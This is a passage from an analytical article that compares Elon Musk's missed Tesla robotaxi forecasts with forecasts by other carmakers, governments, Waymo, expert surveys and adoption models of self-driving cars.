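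A single prediction can contain both kinds of error. In 2025, Musk's forecasts were a fairly good guide to whether Tesla would soon carry a passenger with no employee in the car, but his numbers were a very poor guide to how many people could get such a ride.

### A more guarded tone in July 2026

On a call in July 2025, Musk said the robotaxi network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". He and his executives were more careful on the earnings call of 22 July 2026, which a Reuters story carried by CTV News compared with the earlier one. Before the Austin launch, Musk had described Tesla's technology as a general solution that would work anywhere, unlike Waymo's city-by-city expansion. On the 2026 call, his executives explained the work of opening individual cities. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, pointed to local rules. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said Tesla wanted to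 fix problems in a small fleet before deploying a large one.

Tesla had already missed the target it gave investors in January 2026, which was to have robotaxis in seven more metropolitan areas by the middle of the year: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Phoenix and Las Vegas. By mid-year it had opened only in Dallas and Houston. It opened in Tampa and Orlando the day before the July call, and had still not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas in December. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's taxis by July, but only 380,000 of those miles, about 15 percent, were without a monitor. Barclays analysts noted that Tesla offered no new expansion targets. The shares were down 13 percent the next afternoon.

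According to the call transcript (Tesla, 2026), Musk gave two reasons for going slowly. One was publicity: "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news." The other was what he called the "march of nines", the improvement in reliability from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent and beyond, in which each extra nine requires cutting failures to a tenth. He thought this was the only thing really holding back the robotaxi service.

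Musk had described the same problem nine years earlier, in his April 2017 TED talk. He said that working 99.9 percent of the time was not the hard part, because nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. He understood the gap between a good demonstration and a car that could drive unsupervised, yet in the same talk he predicted that such a car was about two years away.

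On the otherwise cautious July 2026 call, Elluswamy said that weekly unsupervised miles had been growing at double-digit rates from one week to the next, and that he expected this to continue for the rest of the year. So far he has been right. The total rose from 380,000 miles at the time of the call to nearly two million by the end of September, converted from the figure 苏 gives in kilometres, or about 18 percent a week. Growth that fast has to slow, since a year of it would multiply the total more than 5,000 times. Still, this forecast, which extended a measured trend by a few months, has done better than most of the dates Musk had given for finished autonomy.

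### Forecasts due on 31 December 2026

Four of Musk's 37 forecasts have deadlines at the end of 2026. One has already come true. In October 2024 he said he expected the Cybercab to be in production in 2026, though he conceded that he tends to be optimistic. The other three forecasts are almost certain to fail.

In April 2025 Musk predicted that "millions of Teslas" would be operating fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. The Texas register lists about 2,000 cars, and adding the Florida fleet would still leave the total far short of two million.

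In July 2025 Musk said "confidently" that during 2026 owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet and remove them. Tesla has now moved the date to 2027.

In the last of the three forecasts, from January 2026, Musk expected fully autonomous Teslas to cover 25 to 50 percent of the country by the end of the year, if regulators agreed, and to be in "dozens of major cities". By early December Tesla had unsupervised cars in eight metropolitan areas, counting Dallas and Fort Worth separately. About a tenth of Americans live in those areas, and most of those people live outside the zones where the cars run. The forecast is still closer than the one for 2025, which was too high by a factor of at least 70. It predicted about three times as many cities as Tesla has, though the gap in people served is much wider.

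On the July call, Musk expected self-driving to be working on Tesla's Semi truck around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October, Moravy said Tesla was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a private buyer cannot steer a Cybercab, and that on Tesla's own schedule, customers will not get the software to drive it unsupervised until mid-2027. Tesla could therefore meet its delivery date with a car that its owner cannot use.

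### What can be said for Musk

Musk sometimes presents his forecasts as certainties. In February 2019 he said he was certain that a Tesla would be able that year to take its owner all the way to a destination without an intervention, and added, "That is not a question mark." He was more cautious in July 2023, when he forecast that Tesla's software would be better than a human driver by the end of the year but added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Although he openly admits that his dates run early, he does not appear to adjust for it, since after ten years of misses his forecasts look no further ahead.

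Musk also attaches conditions to his forecasts that later accounts tend to drop. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would "technically be able to" serve half the US population by the end of the year, assuming regulators approved (Fortune, 2025). CTV News left out the condition in its summary a year later. That is unfair to Musk, but the forecast was wrong even with the condition included. Tesla was not technically able to serve half the country at the end of 2025, when it had yet to carry a member of the public in Austin without a monitor. In his own remark about the march of nines, Musk identified reliability as the constraint. Moravy put more of the blame on regulators, who may well explain some of the delay in particular cities.

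The best argument for Musk is that Tesla did build a driverless taxi. On the July call Elluswamy recalled that experts had long insisted a car needed radar, detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tesla's taxis now carry the public in small areas with cameras alone and no employee in the car. Their 380,000 miles are too few to show how safe they are, since American drivers average roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles. Musk's record is poor evidence about when a technology will arrive and much weaker evidence that it never will. Anyone who concluded from his missed dates that Tesla would never run a driverless taxi was also wrong.

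### The lawsuits over his timelines

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, filed in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023, shareholders alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe and capable the self-driving technology was and when it would be finished. The court dismissed the case on 30 September 2024.

The court found that the safe harbour in American securities law for statements about the future protected Musk's timelines, according to a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025). The safe harbour covers a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. The court applied a different label, "puffery", to claims such as "absurdly safe" and "superhuman", though accounts of the ruling often reduce all of it to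 that term, which means boasts too vague for an investor to rely on. It also found that the investors had not adequately alleged intent to deceive, since Musk's access to information and his eye for detail did not show that he had learned anything that contradicted his forecasts.

The investors, led by pension funds, appealed and lost. On 2 December 2025 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). They considered eight statements about timing and found that at least four were clearly opinions. An opinion can be fraudulent if the speaker does not hold it, but the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved his dates. Tesla's letters to California's motor vehicle department in late 2020 and March 2021 did not help the investors, because Tesla wrote them after some of the forecasts and did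 not call the timeline impossible. In January 2026 the panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

The appeal ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it is consistent with an earlier ruling. In January 2021, the same court protected Musk's 2017 forecasts that Tesla would build 5,000 cars a week, even though factory staff had told him the goal was unreasonable, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

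Neither decision makes the forecasts any more reliable, because the judges were considering whether the investors had a case that Musk lied, and a forecaster can be sincere but repeatedly wrong. According to the 2025 ruling, Tesla had told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". By Tesla's own account, then, he chose his dates by assuming that recent progress would continue, without a nearly finished system to base them on.

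A separate suit by Tesla customers concerns hardware more than dates. They say the company misled them by stating on its website that cars built since October 2016 had everything needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues.

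Tesla held its October earnings call five days later. One of the questions with the most shareholder votes was when owners of cars with Tesla's third-generation computer, which Musk presented in April 2019, would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. According to the question, Tesla had acknowledged that these cars cannot support unsupervised driving. Musk had said in July that upgrading them would make financial sense "at some point". Lambert reports that Tesla skipped the question and answered others that had fewer votes.

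## Dates given by other companies, governments and analysts

Musk's dates were ordinary when he started giving them. Between 2012 and 2017, most carmakers, suppliers and technology companies that made forecasts named the same few years, from 2018 to 2021. His forecasts became unusual in 2019, when he promised a million robotaxis while many of the others were withdrawing their forecasts.

In 2018 the consultancy BDO averaged the industry's predictions for when self-driving technology would be ready. The average was 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing firms and suppliers and 11 June 2021 for carmakers, according to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018). Musk's 2020 is close to both. But companies meant very different things by "autonomous". According to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, Toyota's prediction for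 2020 was a car that could get on and off a highway and change lanes without the driver's input, while Nissan's was one that could cross city intersections in heavy traffic. Most executives who talked about self-driving had Level 3 or 4 in mind, according to Emerj's *Self driving car timeline*.

### Twelve forecasts compared

Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* lists 26 predictions, with the news report or interview each came from. In 2021, Gizmodo Australia looked back at several others, including those by Lyft, Baidu and the news site Business Insider. The table has ten forecasts from these two collections and two by Chris Urmson. As with Musk's forecasts, a date given only as a year is treated as 31 December of that year, and slips marked "so far" are measured to 5 December 2026.

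| Event | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | Sergey Brin, Google | Autumn 2012 | Google's driverless cars on the market | 2018 | 1 year 9 months, if taxi rides count |
| First service | nuTonomy, a start-up | August 2016 | Self-driving taxis in Singapore | 2018 | At least 7 years |
| First service | Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheel or pedals for ride services | 2021 | 4 years 11 months so far |
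| First service | Chris Urmson, Aurora | April 2019 | Small-scale deployments | April 2024 | None (met in October 2020) |
| Scale | Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary | September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | September 2025 | 1 year 2 months so far |
| Scale | Business Insider | 2016 | Ten million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | 5 years 11 months so far |
| Scale | John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | 4 years 11 months so far |
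| Scale | Chris Urmson, Aurora | March 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless cars on the road | March 2024 | 2 years 8 months so far |
| Private cars | Andy Palmer, Nissan | August 2013 | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, able to drive in cities | 2020 | 5 years 11 months so far |
| Private cars | Stefan Moser, Audi | October 2014 | The next A8 able to drive itself with full autonomy | 2017 | 8 years 11 months so far |
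| Private cars | Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | 5 years 11 months so far |
| Private cars | Harald Krüger, BMW | May 2016 | A self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | 4 years 11 months so far |

Two of the four forecasts of a first self-driving service came true, one before its deadline and the other less than two years after it. None of the eight forecasts about scale or private cars has come true yet.

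At the signing of California's law on autonomous vehicles, Brin said Google would let more of its employees use the cars during 2013 and would need no more than five years after that to bring them to market. Waymo, which inherited the project, opened its Chandler service 21 months after that deadline, the end of 2018. If taxis count, this is the most accurate forecast in the table by someone predicting his own company's driverless cars, but if Brin meant cars for sale, it is still unmet.

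Ford and nuTonomy also made promises about their own products, and neither kept them. In 2021, the year Ford had named, people could hail a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. A forecast that some company would open a driverless service by then would have been right. Predicting which company would do it was much harder, and executives nearly always made forecasts about their own.

Some accounts overstated Ford's promise. The University of Maryland's *Autonomous vehicles* calls the 2021 car Level 5, but it also describes taxi services in restricted urban areas, which would make the car Level 4. Ford planned to sell such cars to consumers by 2025. Brooks recounts that Ford and Volkswagen instead closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, after spending $3.6 billion on it.

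Reports gave even earlier dates for two other carmakers. Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on public roads in Gothenburg in 2017, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Your next car may be driverless*. It had not done so by May 2019, when trials everywhere still used safety drivers, as Brooks noted. Emerj cites an early 2017 Reuters report of a rumour that General Motors planned to deploy thousands of self-driving cars with Lyft in 2018. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, did not begin charging for driverless rides until June 2022, and General Motors later closed it.

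### Scale and private cars

For the scale forecasts, the size of the shortfall is more informative than the delay. Business Insider forecast ten million self-driving cars for 2020, and the World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) repeated the estimate. In late 2026 the world had about 13,000 robotaxis, or one for every 770 cars forecast. Business Insider did say that not all of the ten million would be fully autonomous. If ordinary driver assistance counts, the number may not have been far off, but then the forecast was hardly about self-driving cars. The site also expected cars that could drive from door to door without any help to debut in 2019, a forecast that is much harder to read generously.

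In January 2016, Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, expected a large number of self-driving cars on the road within three years and mass production in full swing by 2021. He gave no number, but the first forecast was wrong by any plausible meaning of "large", since the trials still used safety drivers in early 2019.

The longest-range company forecast on Driverless Future's list has not yet come due. In August 2015 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said he expected Uber's fleet to be driverless by 2030, and so cheap and common that nobody would need to own a car. Uber gave away its self-driving unit in December 2020 and, as Brooks notes, paid $400 million to have it taken over. Uber would now have to meet Kalanick's date with cars from Waymo and its other partners.

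Governments did no better than companies. Foxx's phrase "all over the world" is hard to judge, but driverless services in the United States, China and the Gulf don't yet fit that description. The British government wanted driverless cars on its roads by 2021, but in late 2026 Waymo and Baidu were still only testing in London.

The private-car forecasts are five to nine years overdue so far, and nobody sells a car that fulfils them. Audi came closest. It offered Level 3 technology on its top models from 2017, but European regulators had still not approved its use in November 2019, according to *Sensing the path ahead for autonomous cars* (Gibbs, 2019). Even with approval, a Level 3 car would not have been the fully autonomous A8 that Moser had announced.

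Musk's April 2019 forecast and Nissan's promise of a car by 2020 have both slipped by five years and eleven months. Palmer made Nissan's forecast more than seven years ahead, so its slip is about 0.8 times the time he allowed, while Musk's is about 3.5 times. BMW's ratio is about 0.9. Audi's is 2.8, because Moser gave his company only three years. Others also named years that were far too early, but Musk named his when there was little time left and much better evidence that it was wrong.

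### Brooks's table of twenty

Since at least 2021, Brooks has used a slide of predictions about driverless cars to show how wrong the industry was. In January 2026 he counted 20 predictions on the slide, 18 of them with dates that had passed by the end of 2025. He wrote that none of those 18 had come true, either by its date or since.

Brooks made the slide from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017, leaving out a few entries at the end that did not fit. He does not name the page, but it was probably Driverless Future's. That page lists 21 predictions, excluding its four oldest and one added after March 2017. Twelve were due by the end of 2020 and three more in 2021. Brooks gave the same counts, and the same total of 21, in his January 2021 scorecard. His later total of 20 may mean that he treats one of Musk's two entries differently.

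This list is a poor sample for estimating how often forecasters are wrong. It contains only predictions with dates, and cautious people tend not to give dates. Ford appears three times and Nissan and Audi twice each, so the misses aren't independent. The list also came from a time of great optimism. If Brooks had taken his snapshot a few months later, it would have included the October 2017 prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Waymo's service opened a year before that deadline, and most people would probably count Huang's prediction as correct.

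The score of zero also depends on a strict reading. Suppose that taxi rides count as being "on the market", that any company's cars will do, and that remote assistance does not disqualify a car. Four of the 18 then pass:

- Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, expected Level 4 cars to reach the market by 2020.
- Richard Holman of General Motors said most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner.
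- Wolfgang Epple, research director at Jaguar Land Rover, said in October 2014 that fully autonomous driving would happen for its cars within ten years.
- Dieter Zetsche, the chairman of Daimler, said cars that needed no human intervention, and perhaps had no steering wheel, could be available by 2025.

Waymo's Chandler service satisfies the first two. Epple's forecast came true, though probably not in the way he expected, because the driverless Jaguars carrying the public around San Francisco by 2024 used Waymo's software. Zoox gave rides in cars without steering wheels in 2025, but the rides were free, and Zetsche had said only that such cars "could" be available.

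Two more forecasts are arguable. Fields said in February 2015 that fully autonomous cars would be on the market within five years. Waymo missed that deadline by eight months, but met it if only the calendar year counts. Foxx's forecast was partly right. The other 12 were wrong on any reasonable reading. Toyota's was the mildest of them because it covered only highway driving, but Gizmodo Australia still listed it as unfulfilled in 2021.

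Brooks would reject all of these passes because of the remote staff. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agrees to count "Waymo style services" when scoring one of his own predictions. Applying that standard to the executives would raise their score from zero to about four in 18, which is still poor. The speaker's company did not supply the technology that made the forecast true in any of the four cases.

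Brooks also thinks the forecasts did harm. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023), he argues that they led people to expect driverless cars to replace human drivers one for one on unchanged streets, and that discussion of how to equip roads for them stopped. He believes better roads could have brought self-driving cars much sooner. Waymo's growth since then shows that a company can manage without new roads, but it is little evidence about whether equipped roads would have been faster, since nobody tried them on a large scale.

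### Forecasts that did well

Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. It launched one in March 2021, about three months late. Honda had promised much less than Ford or Nissan, since Level 3 still needs a driver, but Audi's trouble with regulators at the same level suggests that the target was not trivial.

The consultancy McKinsey made a better forecast. It wrote in 2017 that Level 4 vehicles would "probably appear" within five years, at first for specific uses and inside geofences, and that proving them safe might take years because they had to handle so many uncommon situations. Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Chandler about two years before those five years were up, with the same restrictions McKinsey had described.

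Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, gave no date. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes him as saying that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to true Level 5, and adding, "We are not even close." His remark has held up, but it would have been hard to disprove quickly, and a planner would have learned less from it than from McKinsey's forecast.

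In 2021, Gizmodo Australia picked out the forecasts from Honda and McKinsey because they already looked good. This selection bias is the opposite of the one in Brooks's slide, and it makes these cases equally useless for estimating a success rate. They do show that the information available in 2017 was enough to make a good forecast of the first service.

### The retreat of 2019

Ford's new chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, then scaled back the plans for Ford's 2021 car, which would work only in a specific area of a city, have a limited top speed and not be for sale. Nick Rogers, the head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, recalled everyone saying four years earlier that the cars would be here by now. He thought the industry could get 80 percent of the way very quickly but would take longer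 to meet the demand for zero accidents.

Urmson's change of mind attracted the most attention. In 2015, when he led Google's project, he told a TED audience that his eldest son, then 11, was due to take his driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self drive cars by 2020*. The deadline was therefore about autumn 2019, when Waymo was carrying only approved riders in one suburb. Urmson had described a commitment, but many people took it as a forecast.

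The day after Musk's Autonomy Day, The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?* reported Urmson's later estimate that driverless cars would be deployed on a small scale within five years and spread over 30 to 50 years. The next month, Brooks discussed an article in The Ringer that quoted only the longer period, and he took that as Urmson's date for Level 5.

The quotation therefore made the retreat look larger than it was. In one of the interviews that Brooks's reader collected, Urmson said in March 2019 that tens of thousands of driverless vehicles would be on the road over the next five years. A year earlier, he had said Aurora's partners wanted a fleet of that size in 2020 or 2021. The world still had fewer than 13,000 robotaxis in late 2026. Tens of thousands may count as "small-scale" to someone thinking about all the cars in America, so his statements don't necessarily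 contradict each other, but his forecast of tens of thousands was wrong.

Some of the new pessimism went too far, and Gibbs's forecast was off by about as much as some of the optimists' had been. In November 2019 he guessed that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for people outside Phoenix, which means 2029 at the earliest. Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco less than three years later, and many other cities followed well before 2029.

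The same thing happened on a smaller scale after Cruise's accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) quotes Brooks as saying that the prospects for robotaxis "took a beating" in 2023, and calls Waymo a money pit for its owner. Waymo may well have been losing a great deal of money, but within six months it opened its San Francisco service to everyone, so Cruise's failure was not a sign that the whole industry was about to shrink.

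There is no sign yet that forecasters became too cautious about private cars. By 2020 Business Insider was saying that total autonomy could be "decades" away, and Gizmodo Australia declined to predict it even for 2030. Both views could still prove correct. Salesky's description of a limited car fits the robotaxis operating in 2026 well, although Argo shut down before it could run a business with them.

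### Waymo's plans for 2018 and 2026

Waymo has the best record of delivering driverless cars, but it has missed its most ambitious targets for scale. In March 2018 it announced a plan with Jaguar Land Rover to build up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars in the first two years of production. The companies said the fleet could serve a million trips a day.

By May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 cars based on the Jaguar. Brooks reports that it had stopped taking deliveries and was fitting out a last 2,000 with the manufacturer Magna in Arizona. Those would bring the total to 3,500, less than a fifth of the number in the plan, years after the cars were due. The plan said "up to 20,000", so Waymo did not strictly break a promise, but the number was a poor estimate of how many cars it would have.

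Waymo's shorter-range targets have been much more accurate. In 2025 it planned to expand from 1,500 cars to 3,500 by 2026, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*. The fleet had reached about 4,000 by October 2026, so Waymo met this target if "by 2026" includes most of that year. It promised service in Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened in both. Brooks listed Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando as cities promised for 2026, and all five were open before September.

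Waymo then promised more new cities than it could open in a year. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* lists San Diego, Detroit and Las Vegas, and Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026) adds Washington and Denver. Waymo opened in San Diego and Denver on 1 September. It may have opened in Las Vegas soon after, because Stumpf counts a fifteenth city in an eighth state, and InsideEVs reported around then that Waymo was bringing driverless rides to Las Vegas. Detroit and Washington appear to have been delayed. Waymo also opened in Nashville and Tampa, which were on neither list.

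Waymo (2026) worded its February 2026 forecast carefully, saying it was "laying the groundwork" for ride-hailing in more than 20 additional cities that year, including Tokyo and London. It served six metropolitan areas then and 14 or 15 by the autumn, an increase of eight or nine. In October it was still testing in Tokyo and London. A company can lay groundwork in a city without carrying passengers, so it would be nearly impossible to show that the statement was wrong. If it is read as a promise of 20 openings, Waymo missed it by more than half.

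Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February and a little over half a million in October, so it would have to almost double its rides in about ten weeks. California accounted for 357,000 weekly rides in September, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data. If California stayed at that level, weekly rides in the rest of the country would have to rise from about 150,000 to more than 640,000. Meeting the target would still give Waymo only a seventh of the daily trips that it and Jaguar described in 2018.

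Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says that unnamed people familiar with Waymo's plans told Semafor the company wanted a fleet of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo had not commented when the Claims Journal report appeared. The company added an average of about 36 cars a week between August 2025 and October 2026. It would need to add about 385 a week to reach 8,000 on time, although counting cars it has built but not yet put into service might help it claim that number.

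To meet the 2027 target, Waymo would have to add about 255 cars a week, seven times the recent rate. That is less far-fetched, since Waymo raised $16 billion in equity and borrowed another $5 billion in 2026, and Hyundai has talked about building "tens of thousands" of cars for it. Waymo would then have 20,000 cars about five years later than its 2018 announcement implied. It would also need enough passengers, and in California its cars already drive nearly half their miles without a rider.

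## Surveys of experts and the public, and adoption models

Most optimistic forecasts of self-driving cars come from people with a financial interest in the industry, according to Litman's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026). Survey results suggest that this interest only partly explains the forecasting errors. Specialists who answered surveys tended to give later dates than executives did at the time. But members of the public, who had no products to promote, gave some of the least realistic answers, and a panel of industry executives gave one of the better forecasts.

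### The public's date of 2030

The largest study, *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019), reports 15 online surveys of 18,970 people in 128 countries, run between June 2014 and January 2019. In each survey, respondents estimated the year in which "most cars will be able to drive fully automatically" in their country. The median answer was 2030. A quarter of respondents said 2025 or earlier, and a quarter said 2050 or later.

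The median forecast will almost certainly be wrong, because most of the cars that will be on the road in 2030 have already been built, and no carmaker sells one that can drive itself everywhere.

The forecast that most cars would drive themselves by 2030 was poor even in 2014. Bazilinskyy and colleagues compare self-driving with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Carmakers introduced stability control in 1995, and it took until 2015 to reach most registered cars in the United States. On that schedule, self-driving would have had to go on sale in 2010, four years before the first survey, to reach most cars by 2030.

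The answers moved only slightly later over time. The median was 2030 in every survey up to 2016, rose to 2035 in two of the three surveys in 2018, and returned to 2030 in the last one. The most optimistic answers changed more. The share of people who named 2020 fell from between 15 and 22 percent in the 2014 to 2016 surveys to between 3 and 5 percent in 2018. Most people who stopped naming 2020 may have done so because it was close. Among the 5,237 people who gave a year in more than one survey, 39 percent moved their date later and 35 percent moved it earlier.

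Unlike Musk's dates, the public's median predicted date barely changed between surveys, even as the time left until it fell from 16 years to 12. This stability may reflect a preference for round numbers rather than good forecasting, since 26 percent of respondents in the last survey gave exactly 2030.

People who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than people who had not. Technical training may have had the opposite effect. When the researchers put the same question to 38 students and staff in an engineering faculty at Delft University of Technology, the median answer was 2040, compared with 2028 among the 113 Dutch people who answered online. The Delft group is too small to settle the matter, but its answers suggest that people can know about the products without knowing how hard they are to build.

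### What specialists expected before 2017

Bazilinskyy and colleagues also report several earlier surveys of specialists. In 2014 Underwood asked 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles when fully automated driving would reach the American market. Fully automated driving meant whole trips, on highways and on city and country streets, with no human intervention. The median forecast for the first such cars to go on sale was 2030, the same year in which the public expected most cars to have the technology.

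About a quarter of the people at the conference worked in the car industry and nearly a third in universities. Their median forecast was much later than the dates executives were giving at the time, such as Audi's 2017 and Nissan's 2020. That median date is still four years away, and the forecast could prove right.

Specialists also disagreed widely. The same year, Begg asked 3,500 transport professionals in London when Level 4 vehicles would be commonplace on British roads. Ten percent said 2030, 20 percent said 2040, 19 percent said 2050 and 30 percent said never.

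The most cautious date came from Steven Shladover, a pioneer of American research on automated driving. He wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075, or at least not much sooner. This is close to a no-earlier-than forecast, which only an early arrival can prove wrong. It has held for ten years, but so far it has been no more accurate than any other forecast of a date after 2026.

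### AI researchers on truck drivers

AI researchers understand much of the technology, and most of them don't work for companies that sell it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016, of whom 82 percent worked in universities. One question was when machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people.

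The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2027. The median was about ten years for respondents whose first degree was from Asia, 11 for North America and 13 for Europe, which puts the regional dates between 2026 and 2029.

With about a year left, the milestone looks unlikely to be reached on time. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, which reports on a January 2025 survey of industry experts, describes the first driverless truck demonstrations, but its respondents expected fully autonomous trucking to become viable only in 2032. Litman points out that commercial drivers also unload, monitor and maintain their vehicles, so trucks could drive themselves well before machines can do everything a truck driver does. A miss in 2027 still would not count heavily against the researchers, because events with a 50 percent chance should fail to happen half the time.

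In the same survey, the researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics. Their median forecast for AI that routinely proves publishable theorems was 43 years away, or about 2059, but by late 2026 AI had already settled some of the most famous open problems in the field. They badly misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, expecting AI to drive a truck more than 30 years before it could do research mathematics.

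### Three rounds of an industry survey

McKinsey has surveyed the industry about self-driving three times, so its results show how quickly the expected dates moved. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the first survey, of 75 executives in 2021. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports the second, conducted in the summer of 2023.

| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Driverless trucks in commercial use | Average change since the previous round |
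|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | |
| Summer 2023 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2 to 3 years later |
| January 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | 1 to 2 years later |

The average predicted date moved back by three to five years between the first survey and the third, which were about four years apart. Respondents in the third survey therefore expected to wait about as long as those in the first. Musk's forecasts show the same pattern, but these respondents were not promoting a particular product.

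The robotaxi date may have moved less than the average. McKinsey reports that it slipped from 2029 to 2030 in the third round, but the article on the second round had already given 2030. Some of the movement may come from differences between the panels. According to Movemnt, 43 of the 91 people in the 2025 survey were from the European Union, where robotaxis are further behind than in the United States or China.

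In 2021, the executives expected private cars to have Level 4 highway pilots, which drive unsupervised on certain highways, by 2024 or 2025. No such car was on sale by then. Executives at start-ups had been more optimistic about the timing than those at established companies.

The robotaxi forecast from the same survey has done much better. The 2021 panel of executives expected large-scale services in 2026 or later, with China and the United States in the lead. If the American and Chinese fleets of late 2026 count as large scale, that panel was right, and the later panels became too pessimistic just before the services grew quickly. If large scale means hundreds of thousands of cars, all three forecasts are still open. Because the 2021 panel said "or later", only large-scale services before 2026 could have proved it wrong.

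Expectations for private cars have fallen further. In 2023, 52 percent of respondents thought the mass market would move towards Level 3 or higher. In 2025, 39 percent did, while the largest group, 49 percent, expected it to centre on advanced driver assistance until 2035. World Economic Forum analysts also expect cars with driver assistance to dominate until at least 2035, and large robotaxi fleets to stay limited to certain cities for a decade.

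### Shared news and different questions

Large surveys can be accurate even when most respondents know little, because individual errors cancel out, but only if those errors are independent. People who read the same headlines about the same companies will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them doesn't correct this. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research showing that even slight social influence can undermine the effect. Their nearly 19,000 responses measure public opinion well but contain far fewer independent judgements about self-driving cars.

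Forecasts can change by many years depending on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 that asked about the same event in two ways. Half of the respondents were asked for the year by which it would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and the other half for its chance of happening within a fixed number of years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first wording gave a 50 percent date 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second.

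They also asked when machines could do every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event as machines being able to do every task. The 50 percent date was 2116 for every occupation and 2047 for every task. The truck-driver question came from the set about occupations. A ten-year gap between two surveys of driverless cars may therefore be due more to differences in the questions than to differences in the people who answered.

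Most of the surveys in the Delft study did not define fully automatic driving. Some respondents may have been thinking of something like Autopilot, which would make 2030 a more sensible answer.

### How an adoption model works

An adoption model starts from a launch date and estimates how many cars will have the technology in each later year. Todd Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has been updating one since 2013. In the April 2026 edition, he assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in some places in the late 2020s.

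Forecasters then estimate self-driving cars' share of new sales, which usually follows an S-shaped curve. Sales grow slowly while the technology is expensive and unreliable, speed up when ordinary buyers can afford it, and level off when only reluctant buyers are left. The pace depends largely on the price premium, the extra cost compared with an ordinary car. Litman expects a large premium to limit self-driving cars to 2 to 5 percent of new sales in the 2030s, and a moderate premium to allow 20 to 40 percent in the 2040s.

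The model accounts for fleet turnover, the rate at which new cars replace old ones. Litman expects self-driving cars to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fleet in the 2040s and does not expect them to reach half before 2060.

An example separates the effect of the launch year from the effect of turnover. Suppose owners replace the oldest 5 percent of cars each year, so every car lasts 20 years. Self-driving cars' share of the fleet is then their average share of sales over the previous 20 years. Suppose also that their share of sales after launch is 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent in successive five-year periods, and 100 percent after that. The table gives their share of the fleet at the start of each year.

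| Year | Launch in 2020 | Launch in 2030 | Launch in 2020, with every new car self-driving at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| 2030 | 6% | 0% | 50% |
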